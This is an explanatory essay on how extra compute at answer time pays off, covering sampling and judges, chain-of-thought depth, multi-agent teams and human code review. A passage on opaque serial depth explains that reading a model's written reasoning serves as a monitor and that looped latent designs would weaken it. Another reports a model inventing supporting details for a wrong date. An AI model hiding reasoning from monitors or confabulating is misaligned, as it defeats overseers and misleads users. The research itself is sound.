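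The return again depends on whether we measure quality or value. Suppose quality is normally distributed, but each standard deviation makes an answer ten times as valuable. An answer as good as the average best of 10 is then worth about 35 times as much as a median one. For the best of 100 the figure is about 320, and for the best of 1,000 about 1,700. Drawing more answers therefore gives the developer an excellent return in value for a while, even though quality improves slowly.

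An imperfect judge removes much of the gain from drawing many answers. If quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the answer it picks is on average only half as far above the mean as a perfect judge's pick. Choosing from a thousand answers with this judge then gives about the same average quality as choosing from a dozen with a perfect one.

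### Five cheaper models and a stronger one

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or very small. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested current models on their SELF-POT benchmark, published in October 2026. They gave five low-cost models 350 tasks, fixed in advance: 60 in competition mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 in everyday apps and 30 on a computer's command line. Each model answered once, and also with extra compute under a fixed limit. Yang and colleagues counted the cost of every model call, including the judge's. For comparison, the more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question once.

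For each programming problem, each model wrote two programs, and a rule kept the one that passed more of the examples printed with the problem. Compared with answering once, this gained 31 correct results and lost none, an average gain of 6.2 points per model. Losses were unlikely because a correct first program passes all the printed examples, and the rule kept the earlier program in a tie.

Next, each model wrote three programs and judged which one to submit. The average score fell by 8.6 points, although the models had more correct programs to choose from. In most of the failures, the model never returned a usable choice, so the system submitted nothing. Yang and colleagues reran the selection on the saved programs and submitted the first non-empty program whenever this happened. This turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at the same cost.

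Checking the programs against the printed examples worked better still. On the same sets of three, it gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 for the original judge. The most any method of choosing could have reached was 457, because the other sets contained no correct program. Skipping the judge also cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. Mathematics problems have no printed examples to check against. On those, the judge with the same safeguard got 186 of 292 right and a three-way vote got 182, a difference that could be chance.

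The programming results also show how much the problems differ in difficulty. GLM-5, one of the five models, solved 66 of the 100 problems with one attempt. If it had had a 66% chance on every problem, three attempts would have solved 96, but they solved 88.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the five. The table compares its number of tasks solved and average cost per task with those of Opus. DeepSeek's costs are at its peak rate, and the off-peak rate is about half that. For the app and command-line tasks, the model drafted two plans and carried out only one, since it can't undo what it has done in an app.

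| Tasks | Flash, one answer | Flash with extra compute | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 46, $0.051 | 52, $0.176 (three answers and a judge) | 57, $0.103 |
| Programming (100) | 99, $0.013 | 99, $0.027 (two programs) | 93, $0.028 |
| Everyday apps (160) | 78, $0.020 | 82, $0.020 (two plans) | 148, $0.097 |
| Command line (30) | 3, $0.307 | 3, $0.363 (two plans) | 13, $1.930 |

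In mathematics, Flash with extra compute cost more than Opus and solved five fewer problems. At the off-peak rate, it would cost $0.088 per problem, slightly less than Opus. A better judge could not have closed the gap, because Flash's three answers included a right one for only 54 problems. In programming, Flash solved 99 problems without extra compute. Opus failed seven, six of them only because its programs used a common software library that the test computer lacked. With that library installed, Opus would also have solved 99.

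In mathematics, Opus costs about 17 times as much as Flash per token of output but only twice as much per answer, so Flash must have written roughly eight times as much text per problem. A cheap model that already reasons at such length can supply fewer extra answers for the same money.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues had found repeated attempts to be a much better bargain on the software bugs. Five attempts by a cheap DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of them for $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. Claude cost over 20 times as much per attempt at the time, and tests could identify the successful fixes.

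Yang and colleagues ran each model only once on each task and setting, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Even Flash's gain from 46 to 52 in mathematics is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the app tasks, comparing plans lowered the five models' average score by more than 4 points, mostly because some of them failed to produce a plan in the required format. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether comparing plans is worthwhile.

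### Brute force on a logarithmic axis

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart of accuracy on a mathematics contest against test-time compute. The points lay close to a rising straight line. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord notes that each step along the bottom axis multiplied the compute, so the line shows a logarithmic return. He calls an exponentially growing need for compute the signature of brute force, which here means trying the same basic approach repeatedly.

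Ord then compares the chart with the results of Brown and colleagues, who used brute force. Their curves are also close to straight between about 20% and 80%, so one can't tell from a straight line on such a chart whether a model reasons well or merely gets more attempts. Ord guesses that o1 did better than brute force, since OpenAI would otherwise hardly have needed so long to develop it, but he finds little evidence for this in the chart.

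If a better method let a model reach every score with a third of the compute, the whole line would shift to the left, which Ord considers a modest improvement. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be a bigger one. Pruning made the line steeper for chess engines, which could then look twice as far ahead with the same compute. Ord wants laboratories to plot brute force and human performance next to their models' results. METR had done part of this for machine learning research tasks, where people's scores rose more steeply with time than the models' scores did. These comparisons need to use the same test, because the slope also depends on the test's mix of easy and hard questions.

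Ord underestimated how fast costs would fall. OpenAI's next model, o3, had scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, at about $3,000 per puzzle. He expected it to take years, though probably fewer than six, for a model to beat that score at $3 per puzzle, the price a person would charge. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. This doesn't affect Ord's argument about the charts, since lower costs can move a line left quickly without making it steeper.

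### Dividing a budget between training and sampling

A developer who intends to draw many answers can plan for it before training. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and drawing k answers takes about 2Nk operations for each token of answer length. If the computation for training and for answering is fixed, a model half the size can be trained on twice as much text and draw twice as many answers. Each of its answers is less likely to be right, unless the extra training text makes up for the smaller size.

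Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas for this trade-off to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. According to the formulas, the best model is much smaller, and trained on far more text, than the balanced rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would give. To test this, they compared models with equal compute for training and equal compute for answering. In predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model got 49.9% right, compared with 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model chosen by the balanced rule. On arithmetic problems with several steps, the 37-million model got 57.9% and a 901-million model 18.4%. Smaller models also did better on the other six tasks.

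According to the two formulas, the 37-million model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could draw 27 answers, while the larger models could draw only one or two. Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right, which assumes a perfect judge that uses no compute. A weak judge would hurt a larger model less if that model is right more often on the first try. Some of the scores were also very low, such as 1.4% against 0.3% on one set of science questions, and the largest models they tested were hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3.

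Small models benefit from many draws only on problems that they can sometimes solve. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal compute, a model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than one with 70 billion on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was nearly always better on programming contests. Eight models from another family, Pythia, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

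Companies already train small models on far more text than the balanced rule calls for, to make each answer cheaper. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its 2023 model, Llama 2, on 2 trillion tokens, almost 290 per parameter.

### What independent draws throw away

When a model draws answers independently, it can't use one attempt to improve the next. On competition mathematics, *ReAPO* (2026) compared independent answers from a small model with pairs of answers, in which the model tried again after a checker rejected its first attempt. Independent answers did slightly better when there were only a few. With many, pairs needed about 1.7 times fewer answers to match the success rate of 2,048 independent ones, so a chain of only two steps saved about 40% of the compute. A processor that is twice as fast can run that chain in the time a slower one takes to produce one answer.

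Longer chains of attempts don't necessarily do better, particularly without a checker. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, tested three methods in which a model keeps building on its earlier answers. On average, 54% of the runs settled within four rounds on a group of similar answers that they then rarely left, and some of those groups contained only wrong answers. Switching between two models helped the runs leave these groups, and they then found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the same number of independent draws did.

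One long attempt can also replace several short ones, and neither is always better. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared two versions of one model, one of which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On one set of programming problems, eight short attempts came within 0.2 points of a single long one in accuracy and took less than half the time and energy. On another set, the long attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times as fast.

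## Letting one model reason for longer

A model can also use extra compute on a single answer by writing out its reasoning first. Each token in this chain of thought depends on the tokens before it. Unlike drawing ten separate answers, making the chain ten times as long makes the computation ten times as deep, meaning that ten times as many steps must run one after another.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the model combines information from earlier positions in the text into each position (attention), then does more arithmetic on the result. The positions can be computed at the same time, so each layer is a wide and shallow computation. A wider model does more arithmetic per layer but has no more layers. Chinchilla has 80, so it processes a question in 80 rounds before it writes its first token, whether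 the question is easy or hard. Each token it writes then joins the input and passes through all 80 layers. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, up to 80,000 layer computations have run one after another.

### What a written step adds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved theorems that formalize this observation in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They represent a task as a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. At any practical width, it can't determine whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. If it writes out T steps, it can carry out any circuit with T gates.

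In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate per token. For each position, its parameters store the type of the next gate and which earlier values feed it. Attention fetches those values, the arithmetic computes the gate, and the model writes the result. The next gate can then use that result as if it had been part of the question. A circuit a million gates deep therefore needs no more layers than one ten gates deep.

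Very short chains add nothing to this kind of power, because parallel hardware can replace their few serial steps. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 have only 1,024 possible sequences, so the hardware could examine them all at once and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it. Each further token doubles the number of sequences, and 100 tokens have about 10^30, which is too many to examine this way.

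The theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. They also allow a different transformer for each question length. Li and colleagues therefore also ran experiments.

### Squaring a number again and again

One of their tasks is repeated squaring. Start with 3, square it, keep the remainder after division by 101, and repeat. The results are 9, 81, 97, 16, 54 and 88, since 81 squared is 6,561, which is 64 × 101 plus 97. Each result depends on the one before. To find the thousandth result directly, a model would have to fit a thousand squarings into its layers or find a shortcut. A model that writes down each remainder only has to do one easy squaring at a time.

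This example has a shortcut. Because 101 is a prime number, 3^100 leaves a remainder of 1, so only the last two digits of an exponent matter. A million squarings raise 3 to the power 2^1,000,000, a number that ends in 76, and 3^76 leaves a remainder of 71. This method takes a few dozen multiplications instead of a million. Turning the deep task into a shallow one this way requires knowing the prime factors of the divisor. If the divisor is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows a fast parallel method, and some cryptography relies on the conjecture that none exists.

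Li and colleagues trained small transformers on repeated squaring, using random primes below 1,000 as divisors. Some models wrote out the intermediate remainders as a chain. Others were trained to predict the same remainders but could not read them back as input, which tests whether a chain helps only by providing more information during training. The models that wrote a chain learned the task even with a single layer, while the others struggled. Repeated squaring has a shortcut when the divisor is prime, so the models without a chain failed to learn that shortcut, but their failure is not evidence that repeated squaring is serial.

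The results were similar for evaluating circuits and for combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. On the rearrangements, models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. On an easier task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, shallow models worked without a chain until the lists became long. The extra tokens help because they carry results forward. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, as many as its reasoning would have needed, and did no better than when it answered at once.

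Some of these tasks are more serial than others. A thousand rearrangements can be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs, and so on, for ten rounds in total. A fixed number of layers still can't handle long enough lists if circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input. Most researchers believe they are weaker, but nobody has proved it for the relevant kind of circuit. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so a shallow circuit probably can't do it, however the work is arranged.

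### Reasoning between two tokens

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measured how much serial computation a model can do that people can't read. They break its arithmetic into operations with at most two inputs, so adding four numbers takes two steps in a row. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between two points that a person can read, such as one written token and the next.

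The upper limits found for Google's Gemma 3 models were 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so a 27-fold increase in size raised the limit only 2.6-fold. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's limit. An automatic method gave a limit of 4,096 steps for a typical mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses about as many parameters per token. The two models also differ in other ways, including their number of layers.

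These are all upper limits, because the same arithmetic might be arranged in a shallower way. A trained model may also use little of the depth it has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind want the measure for safety reasons, because people can monitor long reasoning by reading it if it has to pass through written text.

Some designs would weaken that safeguard. A model could feed its internal numbers back through its own layers many times before it writes anything, and its hidden depth would grow with every loop. A practical reason to build such a model is that it can finish parallel work in fewer steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that a chain of thought works through a computation one gate at a time, even when some gates could run in parallel, so its length follows the total work. Looped layers can compute a whole level of gates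 at once, so the number of loops follows the number of levels. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 written additions but only ten loops.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems, such as reasoning, decision-making and simulating physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. It starts from the common belief that P-complete problems have no highly parallel solution, which would put these problems beyond networks of fixed depth. Making a network shallower by known methods often requires making it exponentially wider, which soon becomes impractical. The conclusion holds if the important problems are of this kind.

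Liu and colleagues support the last condition with two examples. In a system called Rule 110, each cell in a row of black and white cells takes its next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours, according to eight fixed rules. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so predicting a row many steps ahead is as serial as computation in general. Collisions between billiard balls can also be arranged to carry out any computation. Liu and colleagues infer that accurately simulating general physical systems requires working step by step. They hypothesize that answering mathematical questions is also inherently serial.

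The belief that P-complete problems can't be solved quickly in parallel is unproved, but the argument is weaker where it moves from worst cases to useful tasks. For example, few people need to predict the motion of billiard balls arranged to work as a computer. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. The travelling salesman problem illustrates both points, because the tour that the nearest-city rule produces probably can't be computed quickly in parallel, while other good tours can. They also concede that on problems too hard for any fast method, the amount of work matters more than its depth.

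Their opening illustration has a similar weakness. They contrast easy Sudoku puzzles, where a player can fill many blanks independently, with hard ones, where each blank depends on the others, and claim that no algorithm can shortcut the hard ones. But processors could try different digits in the same blank at once and drop those that lead to a contradiction. This takes more total work but replaces some of the sequential steps.

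Even a truly serial problem can use a lot of parallel hardware if each step is large, as in the engineer's wing simulation. The hypothesis applies most strongly to tasks with a long chain of small steps, and we cannot use complexity theory to estimate how much valuable work consists of such tasks.

### One long chain or many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task in which long chains of thought have an enormous advantage. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to identify the one destination that is connected to the start.

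In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths of equal length, with the start and the destinations at their ends. If each step of reasoning reveals the neighbours of one point and the paths have length 100, then 99 steps are always enough to follow the right path to its end. With 49 steps or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly 50%, whatever the method. A vote among a million such chains has the same 50% chance, because none of them has any information about the answer.

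The second version has many junctions in a row. At each, a short route and a route twice as long lead to the next junction, and the model cannot tell them apart in advance. A chain therefore takes the short route about half the time, and a typical trip is 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. To finish within a budget of 1.2 times the shortest trip, a chain has to guess right at far more than half the junctions.

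With 1,000 junctions, their bounds imply that such a chain beats a coin toss by less than one part in a trillion. Majority voting would need more than 10^24 chains to be right two thirds of the time. A checker that could recognise a completed path would reduce the number of chains needed, but it would still be more than a trillion. A single chain with twice the budget, or 2.4 times the shortest trip, fails less than once in a hundred million attempts.

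These bounds are proved only for a simplified reasoner that begins at the starting point and moves from neighbour to neighbour. A real transformer might look several links ahead at each step. Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove that, for transformers, no practical number of fixed-length chains can replace one long chain on this kind of task, but the proof relies on another unproved conjecture about shallow circuits. In their experiments, both a small transformer trained for the task and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model showed the predicted pattern over part of the range, where a slightly shorter chain needed many more parallel attempts to compensate.

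Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the same pattern with simple bookkeeping. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, followed by a list of words whose numbers the model had to add up. They measured the longest list each model could get right at least 80% of the time. Large models that had to answer without writing any reasoning managed at most about six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

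To compare the two uses of compute, Sinha and colleagues drew many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B, using about as many tokens in total as one written chain of reasoning, and took a majority vote. Voting helped slightly but was still far less accurate than the written chain. Addition is a highly parallel task, so the failure reflects what current models have learned rather than a limit on all transformers. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the main test with chains of matrix multiplications, which probably exceed what a fixed number of layers can do. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

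Long chains need very reliable steps. If each step is right with probability p and one mistake ruins the answer, the chain length at which a model succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a chain about ten times as long. In practice the errors are not independent. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, models that answered directly, including larger ones, made more mistakes afterwards. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

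Mathematics problems seem to be different. Sinha and colleagues note that sampling many answers and taking a vote has been highly competitive there. This is probably because a typical contest problem takes a modest number of steps and the hard part is choosing the right approach. Each new attempt gives the model another chance to choose. Long chains also take more computation per token, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. One chain of 10,000 tokens requires ten times as many of these comparisons as ten chains of 1,000.

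A developer can mix the two. One method that Rance and colleagues tested writes 12 answers at once in each of five rounds, so it produces 60 answers in about the time needed to write five. After the first round, each new answer builds on a few of the previous ones. On average, 73% of these runs had settled on a group of similar answers by the fourth round, compared with about 44% for the two methods that improve one answer at a time. Luck had less effect on whether a settled run found a right answer. In pairs of settled runs on the same question, only one of the two had found a right answer in about 10% of cases, against 17% to 19% for the other methods. Alternating between two models raised the mixed method's accuracy by at least 2.2 percentage points.

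### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In its written reasoning, it often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

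Gema and colleagues drew five answers from DeepSeek R1 to each question and ranked them by length. On the questions with the most distractions, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when they asked the model to reason for longer, so long answers may be a sign that the model was already confused. On their logic puzzles, several models also did better when told to reason for longer, even though answers that happened to be longer were less often right. Opus's accuracy on the fruit question fell in both kinds of test, which is stronger evidence that longer reasoning can itself reduce accuracy.

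Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy from longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. The declines they found were on tasks they designed to provoke failure, so the results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, not that it often does.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without internet access. For most models, more reasoning brought little or no gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its scores barely changed.

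Wrong answers sometimes became much more common with longer reasoning. On one set of questions, the share that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning grew more than eightfold. For 95% of the questions it newly got wrong, the model had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which it suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, and ended up fairly sure of a wrong date.

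Their explanation is that reasoning cannot create information. A model that never learned a person's birthday cannot work it out, because nothing else it knows implies the date. Reasoning helps only when the answer follows from facts the model already has. This fits the exceptions. On the set whose questions combine several facts, GPT-5 gained a few points from a moderate amount of extra reasoning, and nothing further from more.

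### Producing the tokens sooner

A long chain of reasoning can still finish sooner if each token takes less time. The limit is usually how fast the chip can read its memory. Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters runs on AMD's MI455X. The chip has to read all 70 billion bytes for each token, which takes about 3 milliseconds, and its arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time. It can therefore generate at most about 330 tokens per second.

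Operators fill the idle time by working on many users' chains at once. The chip reads a parameter once and uses it for a hundred chains. This makes each token much cheaper but doesn't speed up any chain. A user who wanted the chip to herself would pay for all the capacity her chain leaves idle, so running a single chain fast costs far more per token than spreading the same work over many chains.

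Splitting the model over several chips speeds up one chain of reasoning. Each chip holds a slice of every layer, so it has less to read from memory, but the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Suppose they do this twice in each of 80 layers and each exchange takes 2 microseconds. The exchanges then add 0.32 milliseconds per token, however many chips share the model.

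| Chips | Reading time per token | Exchange time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 ms | none | 330 |
| 8 | 0.38 ms | 0.32 ms | 1,400 |
| 64 | 0.05 ms | 0.32 ms | 2,700 |
| 512 | 0.01 ms | 0.32 ms | 3,100 |

Amdahl's law applies here too, with the exchanges as the serial part. Eight chips make the chain about four times as fast, and adding more could never make it more than about nine times as fast. Giving each chip a different set of whole layers would not speed up a single chain, because each chip would have to wait for the one before it.

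Some manufacturers reduce both delays with special hardware. The Cerebras CS-3 uses a single processor made from a whole silicon wafer, with its fast memory spread among the arithmetic units. Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of the hardware that serial reasoning needs, because it can move data on the chip extremely quickly. A model that fits on one wafer also avoids having to exchange data between chips.

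Another method, speculative decoding, uses parallel hardware to get ahead in the chain. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, which takes little longer than writing one token because it reads its parameters only once. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and then adds a token of its own. If each guess is right with probability a, and the small model guesses k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

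(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

If each guess is right 80% of the time, four guesses give 3.4 tokens per pass, eight give 4.3, and adding more can never give more than 5. The real gain is smaller because the small model takes time to run. Work on rejected guesses is also wasted, as when chess threads search lines that a single thread would have skipped. The method works because much of a written chain is easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase or a number copied from the line above. Tokens that the small model cannot predict still have to be generated one at a time.

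## Teams of AI agents working at once

A developer can also divide one task among several agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result and chooses its next action. Each agent does a different part of the task, whereas a developer who draws ten answers to one question has every copy attempt the whole question independently. Agents on a team may need each other's findings. For example, one might read a company's accounts while another looks for news about its competitors, and the news may change what the first should look for.

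A team therefore has to divide the task, exchange findings, and fit the parts together at the end, none of which repeated sampling requires. Some information also gets lost, because an agent working alone can look back at everything it has read and done, while a team member knows about the others' work only from what they write to it. On the other hand, a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so ten agents together can take in ten times as much as one.

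### Why a larger team can be slower

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes, of which 10 can't be split and 90 divide evenly among any number of workers. By Amdahl's law, a very large team would need little more than 10 minutes. If a lead agent also spends 2 minutes on each worker, writing its instructions and reading its report, the job takes 10 + 90/n + 2n minutes with n workers. The last column of the table shows a 100-minute job in which 80 minutes can't be split.

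| Workers | 10 minutes can't be split | 80 minutes can't be split |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no lead | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 59 | 94 |
| 4 | 41 | 93 |
| 7 | 37 | 97 |
| 16 | 48 | 113 |
| 45 | 102 | 170 |

The best number of workers is the square root of the ratio of splittable time to the lead's time per worker, or about 7 for the first job and 3 for the second. Quadrupling the splittable work only doubles the best team size.

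If the total token budget is fixed, a larger team can also do worse work. Suppose the agents share 4,800 tokens and every pair has to exchange messages, using 200 tokens per pair. Four agents form six pairs, so one round of messages uses 1,200 tokens and leaves each agent 900 for its own part. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so one round would take 9,000 tokens, almost twice the whole budget.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

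In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts and about the same total budget, on average 4,800 tokens per attempt. In the simplest teams, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Some other teams had a lead agent that handed out work and checked the results. Others debated until they agreed, and others had a lead agent but also let workers send some messages directly to each other.

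The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed. A few of the entries are calculated from the relative changes that the paper reports.

| Tasks | One agent | Team without any exchange | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office work with many tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command line | 34 | 35 | 28 |
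| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Financial analysis splits naturally among agents. One agent studied news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. Crafting items in a game has no such natural split. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up a recipe takes one instant step and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens they needed for keeping track of the game. Across all the tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results ranged from 70% worse to 81% better.

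Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is little left to gain and coordination still uses tokens. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on the two software tests. But the effect is no longer statistically significant once they account for similarities among results on the same set of tasks. Six sets of tasks are also too few to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from that of a task that doesn't split, and the crafting tasks had both. On the command-line tasks, a single agent completed only 34%, yet adding a lead agent and workers still lowered the score.

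The paper reports that teams without any exchange amplify errors 17-fold, but this is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose from 53% to 63%. The paper also reports that a team with a lead agent achieved about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as a single agent, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets. If the teams used more tokens, the comparison is biased in their favor.

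Larger teams used much more of their effort on coordination. A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning and response per task, a team with a lead needed 28, and a team that combined a lead with direct messages needed 44. Kim and colleagues fit a curve on which doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns, and infer that beyond three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason well. However, when they varied team size directly from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. The return from adding agents therefore rises, peaks and then falls, unlike any of the four shapes described at the start.

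The peak would probably come at a larger number of workers on larger jobs. A budget of 4,800 tokens is about seven pages of text. By the square-root rule, a job with 100 times as much splittable work supports ten times as many workers if briefing each one takes the same amount of work. The experiment shows that coordination uses up much of a small budget, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that work for days.

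A later experiment also found that adding agents is efficient only up to a point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Teams of agents built web applications, and the number of tokens each agent used fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. Total token use kept rising throughout. Tokens per agent should fall at first because each agent has a smaller share of the work, so the minimum marks the team size beyond which extra coordination adds more tokens per agent than dividing the work saves. It does not show that eight agents build the best application or finish soonest.

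### What one developer reports about its own system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several copies of its model Claude research a topic together. In results quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 on the company's internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one company at a time and failed.

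The teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about 4 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own test. The single agent wasn't given the extra tokens, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from dividing the work or from using more tokens. Dividing the work seems to have mattered on the board-member question, at least, because no company's list depends on any other's.

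According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, Anthropic wrote that teams of agents were a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, such as most coding tasks. It added that language models were not yet good at delegating to one another.

In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, teams with strong workers and a weaker lead did better than teams with a strong lead and weaker workers, for all three companies' models. This raises the question of whether Anthropic's system, which had the stronger model in the lead, would have done better with the models swapped. But Sonnet 4 was only somewhat weaker than Opus 4, and the two groups' tests used different tasks.

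### Human review sets the pace

Many teams include people, and then the slowest step is often a human one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The paper measures output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before they are added to the product. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

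The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from 19% to 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance.

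By Amdahl's law, human review should have capped the company's gains, but the company avoided the cap by removing much of that review. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure would not reveal code that is harder to maintain or defects that take years to appear.

Each additional pull request also cost far more. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on the main AI coding tool rose 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Based on these figures alone, output grew about 13% with each doubling of spending (an exponent of 0.18). The return could be higher, because the July figure leaves out another AI tool that developers still used then. It could also be lower, because other changes at the company may have raised output. He et al. compared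 developers with coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 1.5-fold to AI. This estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which made large gains more likely than elsewhere.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the same narrowing across more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows output for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

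| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

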